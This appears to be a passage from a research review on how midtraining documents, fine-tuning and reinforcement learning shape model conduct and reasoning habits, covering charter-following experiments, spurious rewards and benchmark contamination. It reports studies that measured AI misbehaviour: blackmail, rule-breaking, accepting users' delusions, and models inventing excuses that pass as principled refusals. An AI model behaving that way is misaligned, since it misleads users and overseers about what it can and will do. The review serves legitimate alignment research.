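Baines and colleagues were surprised that so few examples could have such an effect. Only 2% of the fine-tuning examples conflict with the charter, but they are stronger evidence against it than that share suggests. The rule "choose the cheapest crew" fits every example, while "follow the charter" fits 8,028 and fails on the other 164. Suppose a dispatcher who follows the charter would pick the cheapest crew by mistake once in 100 times. By the Bayesian reasoning of the persona selection model, each conflicting example then makes the charter rule about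 100 times less plausible compared with the low-cost rule, so a few could outweigh a strong initial belief in the charter rule.

A more realistic dataset might contain conflicts in both directions. Baines and colleagues tried one where 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest were ambiguous. This mix also removed most of the documents' effect.

When they repeated the experiment on Qwen, they replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that went against the specification. With 2% of the answers replaced, the misconduct rate of the Qwen2.5 model midtrained on the documents rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, it was 65%. Midtraining protected the model in that experiment, but not enough to make a small amount of bad data harmless. Qwen3 was less sensitive to such data.

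### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers hope that documents will help with situations that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. To test this, Baines and colleagues described all seven of the charter's rules in the documents but left two out of the fine-tuning. One bars crews that have already made three voyages in a week, and the other breaks ties in favour of crews that have been passed over more often. This time, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter.

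On the two rules missing from the fine-tuning examples, GLM-4.5-Air chose the right crew 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% of the time after training on unrelated text. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 37% and 26%. The documents helped, but even after training that repeated the rules many times, the models often failed to follow them. On the five rules that the examples covered, both versions of each model did almost perfectly, so the documents weren't needed there.

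About half of the charter documents contained worked cases in which a dispatcher applies a rule to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with general descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models. In a separate experiment, they replaced the worked cases for all the rules and used ambiguous fine-tuning. Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 22% of the time with no charter documents, 37% with descriptions alone and 65% with the usual mixture.

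A worked case in a company memo demonstrates the right answer, as an SFT example does, though in a different format. Much of what looks like learning from stated principles may therefore be learning from examples that appear earlier in training. The stories that improved Claude's behaviour both showed AIs acting well and explained their reasons, so we can't tell from that result which kind of learning caused the improvement.

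Fine-tuning can even make a model less likely to follow rules that the examples leave out. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4 and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that showed four of the language's rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, but left out four others, such as writing AND in capitals. GLM-4.5-Air used the demonstrated rules 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 91% after 1,024 examples. Its use of the other rules fell from 75% to 50%. The examples didn't contradict those rules, but the model apparently learned to write code without them.

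The charter documents also had less effect when RL replaced SFT as the last step. Baines and colleagues give the effect in their discussion as 34 points after SFT and 8 after RL, but the contrast may be smaller, because their full table of results shows a gap of 20 points after SFT (40% against 20%). The effect after RL may be weak because RL builds on what a model already does. Before the last step, the model with charter documents chose the cheapest crew 32% of the time and the charter's crew 26% of the time. The training tasks rewarded both habits equally, so the rewards did not steer the model towards the charter.

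### Broader principles

The charter is a simple set of invented rules, and a constitution about honesty or care for users might work differently. Baines and colleagues summarise another 2026 study, *Constitutional Midtraining* by Cho, Tice and colleagues, which found benefits in several settings. The effects were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure or when training after SFT conflicted with the constitution's principles. The charter result was similar, although those principles were closer to the ones developers use.

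Google DeepMind tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits through midtraining documents and SFT data. The documents were imitation blog posts, emails and research papers about a Gemini that has the traits. The SFT data consisted of conversations in which the assistant shows these traits while giving advice. The team then tested the models in situations unlike those in training, such as playing a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm his delusions, or facing pressure to break rules to meet a target.

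SFT improved the results on all four safety tests. Midtraining improved most of them, and often added to the benefit of SFT. For many weeks, the team had seen no benefit from midtraining and had often found that it damaged the model's abilities. The team had more success once it started from a pretrained model instead of one already trained to chat.

Some of this damage could be mistaken for good behaviour. A model that had forgotten how to use its tools might invent an excuse for not using them, and the excuse would look like a principled refusal in a test that gives the model a chance to misuse them. Before concluding that a document improved a model's conduct, researchers should check that the model can still do the harmless version of the task.

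The team also found that its SFT data taught habits it hadn't intended. Examples in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification led one model to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?". In another case, the team suspected that opening a reply with emotional reassurance made the model more likely to accept a user's delusions. It removed the examples with such openings and retrained the model. Reassuring openings fell from 26% to 20% of replies, but the model accepted delusions about as often as before, so the suspicion was probably wrong.

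### Stated principles and actual conduct

Google DeepMind's midtrained models could describe the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Midtraining was much better than SFT alone at teaching models to name the traits, although SFT had a more consistent effect on conduct. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they turned their constitution documents into questions and answers. The original documents taught the model more facts about the constitution than the chat version did, but the two versions gave closer results on open-ended questions about how to behave.

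They suggest that a model gets used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, while chats mostly teach it how to use what it knows. If that is right, a model trained on both may get its account of its principles mainly from the documents and its conduct mainly from the chats.

A model's account of its principles can depend on how the question is worded. After training on the constitution, Claude models answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently. The difference remained when the fine-tuning data included answers that followed the constitution closely, and also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character. A researcher who asks only about Claude may be measuring what the model knows about a character called Claude.

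A model's knowledge of its principles sometimes does match its conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on different sets of constitution documents, and the models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But all of these models went through the same general fine-tuning, which was not designed to contradict the constitution. Knowledge of the principles may be a reasonable guide to conduct when no later training has worked against them.

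The two charter models sounded alike in conversation, but one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. Both recited the rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and they were about equally likely to say that they would put a rule before profit. An auditor who only interviewed them would trace both models' principles to the midtraining documents. Those documents do account for what both models say, but the second model's choices depend far more on 164 fine-tuning examples.

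## Reasoning habits credited to reinforcement learning

Reasoning models check their work, abandon approaches that fail and may write thousands of words before answering. People usually credit these habits to RL, partly because DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed them after RL was applied directly to a base model. But RL can only strengthen responses that a model already produces, so the habits must have existed in some form in the base model. Deciding which stage to credit therefore depends on how rare they were before RL and where they came from.

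### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers often study this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model's score on a test is the average over all the problems. Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

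pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 4 correct answers in 16 attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 66/120, or 45%.

The next table shows an invented test with two problems.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success per attempt on problem B | 5% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 7.5% | 45% |
| pass@128 | 99.9% | 50% |

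The RL model is six times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the base model solves both problems if it gets enough attempts. RL seems to have sharpened the model, making it better at finding solutions it could already reach, but also to have lost one of those solutions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) describe real results of this kind in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with RL did better than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but that the advantage shrank as the number of attempts rose towards 128.

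This inference can fail in several ways. A model that has no method for solving a problem but guesses the answer once in 50 attempts has a pass@128 of 92%, so a high score may reflect luck. If both models score close to 100%, the test can't show anything RL added. And a base model that succeeds once in 100 attempts may be useless to anyone who can't tell which attempt is right.

If the RL model is still ahead at k = 128, that doesn't prove RL created the ability, because the base model may just need more attempts. A base model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of only 1.3%. But language models give almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts nearly every ability would count as amplified rather than created. A more useful limit for k is the number of responses the model writes per problem during RL. With groups of 16, the same base model would produce a right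 answer in about one group in 600, so RL would have very few correct answers to reinforce.

### Habits that have to be there first

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same RL to two base models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines some numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 through (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

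The researchers suspected that four habits explained the difference: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. Even Llama 3.1 70B rarely backtracked.

To test this, they fine-tuned the models on a small set of Countdown solutions before RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, with instructions to show particular habits. These are the results for Llama:

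| Fine-tuning before RL | Llama's result after RL |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | About as good as Qwen or better |
| The same habits, but only wrong solutions | As good as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | About 30–35% |

The third row is the most informative because the wrong solutions could not have taught Llama the right answers, so it must have benefited from the habits. The last row rules out the extra length as the reason. When Llama had learned all four habits, RL then strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

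This is good evidence that RL on this puzzle depends on earlier habits, although it covers one task and two small models. The results also show how counting phrases can mislead. Early in RL, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on its mistakes. A researcher who searched for the comments might conclude that RL had removed the habit of checking.

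Gandhi and colleagues then tried to teach the habits through ordinary next-token training. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits and others that hardly did, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions with reasoning and answers. They trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other, then applied RL. Llama matched the smaller Qwen model when trained on the first set but improved little when trained on the second.

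This shows that earlier training text can supply the habits, but it doesn't show where Qwen got them. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, checking and backtracking were uncommon. Qwen may have seen very many such pages, or its developer may have added worked reasoning written by a model. Its training data isn't public, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

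### Midtraining that prepares a model for RL

A few million tokens were enough for a puzzle, and in *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to do the same for mathematics in general with much more data. When they applied RL to Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics problems, it tended to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Qwen2.5 3B wrote steadily longer solutions and improved on nearly every test.

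They then midtrained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens each and applied the same RL:

| Midtraining data | Effect after RL |
|---|---|
| Web pages from FineMath | Small gain, with the same repetition |
| Web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro | Large gain |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% short worked solutions | No better than the web pages alone |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% long reasoning | Larger gain, but training became unstable |

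Both sets of web pages were about mathematics and each model was trained on the same number of tokens, so more training on mathematics can't fully explain the difference. The quality of the pages also mattered. Adding 1% instruction data made the short solutions useful, but training on long reasoning still collapsed until the team changed the prompt and raised the length limit in steps.

Some of the benefit appeared only after RL. Two copies of Llama, midtrained on 70 and 100 billion tokens, scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token copy did better afterwards. As in the controlled study of leaked test questions, comparing the models before RL would not have shown this effect of earlier data.

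In their final version, Wang and colleagues midtrained Llama on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion from one of three mixes. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter model whose mix contained long reasoning performed about as well as Qwen2.5 3B. The same RL had done little for the original Llama, so midtraining largely decided whether RL worked.

However, the long reasoning came from other reasoning models, including DeepSeek's, which had themselves been trained with RL. RL may therefore have shaped these habits in an earlier model before Llama learned them by predicting that model's text. Habits seemed to pass between models similarly in Google DeepMind's experiments with SFT answers. Llama could have learned to backtrack in midtraining even if RL had made backtracking common in the models that produced the text. The team's plans for future work include building such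 base models without text from reasoning models.

### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mainly brings out what a base model can already do, the rewards might not even need to be right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math 7B with five kinds of reward. The gains are in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

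| Responses that earned a reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the model's own most common answer, from 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any response with an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. A researcher who tested a new reward on this model and found a gain of 20 points could easily have attributed the gain to that reward.

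The effect did not consistently appear in other model families. The two OLMo 2 models improved clearly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that use very little correct feedback. These methods worked consistently on Qwen models but often did nothing for the others.

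Random rewards should cancel out on average, so it isn't obvious how they can teach a model anything. In a February 2026 version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. When the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, clipping blocks updates that would push the ratio further out and allows only those that would bring it back.

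*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why clipping favours likely tokens. If a token's old probability is 0.5, the clipping band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the token can leave it in either direction. If the old probability is 0.85, the band runs from 0.68 to 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the token can only fall below the band, where clipping allows only upward updates. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its probability.

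### Better reasoning or remembered answers?

Researchers disagree about what the random rewards amplify in Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to a habit of writing Python code as part of the reasoning, even though the model can't run the code. Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math 7B's answers contained code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After RL with random or wrong rewards, about 90% or more of the answers contained code.

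A quick calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. If the two success rates stayed the same, the model's accuracy before RL would be

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%

Even if every answer contained code, accuracy would rise only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, whereas training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Either the success rates changed too, or something else also improved. Code may also be more common on problems that are easier for the model, which would make its benefit even smaller.

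Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen remembered the test. They showed models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could complete its text exactly and give the right answer:

| | MATH-500: text completed | MATH-500: right answer | LiveMathBench: text completed | LiveMathBench: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

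The version of LiveMathBench used in the test came out in May 2025, after Qwen2.5. It is hard to see how a model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word without having seen them. Qwen also often gave the right answer when shown only part of a problem, which suggests that it remembered solutions as well as problems.

The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math 7B on these problems, and it eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

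Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work because the model remembers the answers. Their evidence that problems leaked is strong, but their arithmetic test differs from the leaked problems in more than whether the model could have seen them. Long calculations with awkward fractions need accurate arithmetic, which writing code without running it may not improve much. They also used a graded reward for answers close to the right one, because exact answers were too rare. New competition problems would be a fairer comparison.

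The first study includes a small test of this kind, using problems from AIME, an American school competition. On the 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 10.2 points when trained with random rewards and 15.3 when trained with correct ones. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This supports the memory explanation, although each year's test has only 30 problems.

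Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat template than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math 7B's apparent gain from RL only brought it back to the score it already had without the template. Random rewards could produce this gain without improving the model's mathematical ability.

Two other studies address the dispute less directly. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used training problems that do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, but the test problems could still have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the model. For these tests, it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. That partly assumes the conclusion, since RL could also have improved the model's reasoning or format.

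Random rewards most likely amplified several things the model had learned before RL, including a familiar answer format, code and remembered solutions. Correct rewards did better on the new problems, so the evidence does not show that RL in general adds nothing.

### Varying all three stages

The researchers in these experiments didn't know everything their base models had learned. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on artificial word problems. Each problem has a known number of arithmetic operations and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A solution counts as correct only if every step is right, so lucky guesses don't raise pass@k.

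In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied RL to problems of different difficulty:

| Test problems | Base model | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Almost always succeeds within 128 attempts | Raises pass@1 but not pass@128 |
| 11–14 operations | Sometimes succeeds within 128 attempts | Raises pass@128 if the RL problems are of this difficulty |
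| 15–20 operations | Almost never succeeds | Also raises pass@128 after RL on problems with 11–14 operations |

Pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points. The last row is the best evidence here that RL can extend an ability, because the model learned from problems at the edge of its ability and then solved harder ones. The choice of problems also explains why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found only sharpening mostly used ordinary mathematics and coding problems, which pretraining covers well.

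In a second experiment, the models saw one setting in pretraining at every level of difficulty, but saw another only in problems with two operations. They then had RL on both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, RL failed to teach the models to solve its harder problems. At 1%, the models learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations. Their solutions to the harder problems often had structures unlike those they had seen in the first setting, so the models weren't only copying earlier solutions.

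Both stages were needed here. Pretraining supplied the simple steps in the new setting, and RL taught the model to combine them. Dividing the credit would be arbitrary, as in the earlier example of two ingredients that work only together. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found something similar when models trained with RL combined functions in new ways that their base model couldn't handle.

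The third experiment divided a fixed amount of computation between midtraining and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of it for midtraining and a little for RL gave the best pass@1 at that difficulty. Using most of it for RL worked better on the hardest problems, though combining the two stages still beat RL alone by 10.8% on them.

The exact thresholds probably don't apply to ordinary language models. One per cent of this pretraining run is 100 million tokens, while 1% of Olmo 3 7B's would be 59 billion, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the share or the amount matters. Still, the experiment shows that whether RL creates reasoning can depend on how difficult the problems are, even for a single base model.

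### Agents and a short test of RL

Developers now use midtraining to prepare models for work as agents, which involves using tools, testing changes and recovering from errors. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's open recipe for this. Most of the data is natural text from software projects, such as proposed changes and whole code repositories, and about 10% is records of AI agents at work.

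The team midtrained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 500 billion tokens of this mix, then gave it the same SFT as a version without midtraining. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, midtraining raised pass@1 from 60.7% to 64.5% and pass@3 from 72.2% to 75.0%. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens, most of the gain disappeared when the team left out the agent records. An agent's habit of testing its changes may therefore come partly from midtraining on records of other agents, even if the agent later goes through RL.

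Singhal and colleagues take the higher pass@3 as a sign that the model can solve more problems, not just the same ones more reliably. But three attempts are too few to show this. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 10% to 30%, its pass@3 rises from 27% to 66%, even though it could already solve the problem before the increase.

They also checked whether the benefit of midtraining lasts into RL. In this test, they trained versions with and without 100 billion tokens of midtraining for 20 RL steps, using the same prompts in the same order. The table gives pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified:

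| | After SFT | After 20 RL steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without midtraining | 61.2% | 60.4% | −0.8 |
| With midtraining | 63.2% | 63.0% | −0.2 |

The midtrained model kept its lead after RL. Its score fell by 0.2 points and the other model's fell by 0.8, so the interaction between midtraining and RL is 0.6 points. That is too small to mean much, since RL improved neither model and the team ran each version once, for 20 steps. Singhal and colleagues say themselves that such a run can't show that midtraining increases what RL adds. A longer run might reveal an effect, as it did for Llama in mathematics.

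### Testing a claim about RL

Anyone who credits a reasoning habit to RL should repeat the experiment on base models from several families, and include a control with random rewards. The control should use the same prompts, number of steps and clipping, because these can change a model even when the rewards carry no information. The useful figure is then

gain due to correct rewards = gain with correct rewards − gain with random rewards

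Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH-500 rose 29.1 points after training with correct feedback and 21.4 points after training without it, a difference of 7.7 points. Reporting only the 29.1 would overstate the effect of correct feedback, since most of the improvement doesn't require it. Both kinds of training need several seeds, and the test should include problems written after the models' training data ended.

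Even if random rewards have no effect, correct rewards may have reinforced a habit the base model already showed occasionally, rather than created a new one. Researchers should therefore look for the habit in many samples from the base model and compare pass@k over a wide range of k. Where possible, they should check the reasoning as well as the answer.

At least one of the base models should have public training data, so that researchers can search it for the habit and remove examples. The OLMo models are the obvious choice, but Olmo 3 Base's midtraining data included worked reasoning. To test whether RL can produce backtracking without such examples, researchers would have to start from the checkpoint saved before midtraining and check the pretraining data for them as well.
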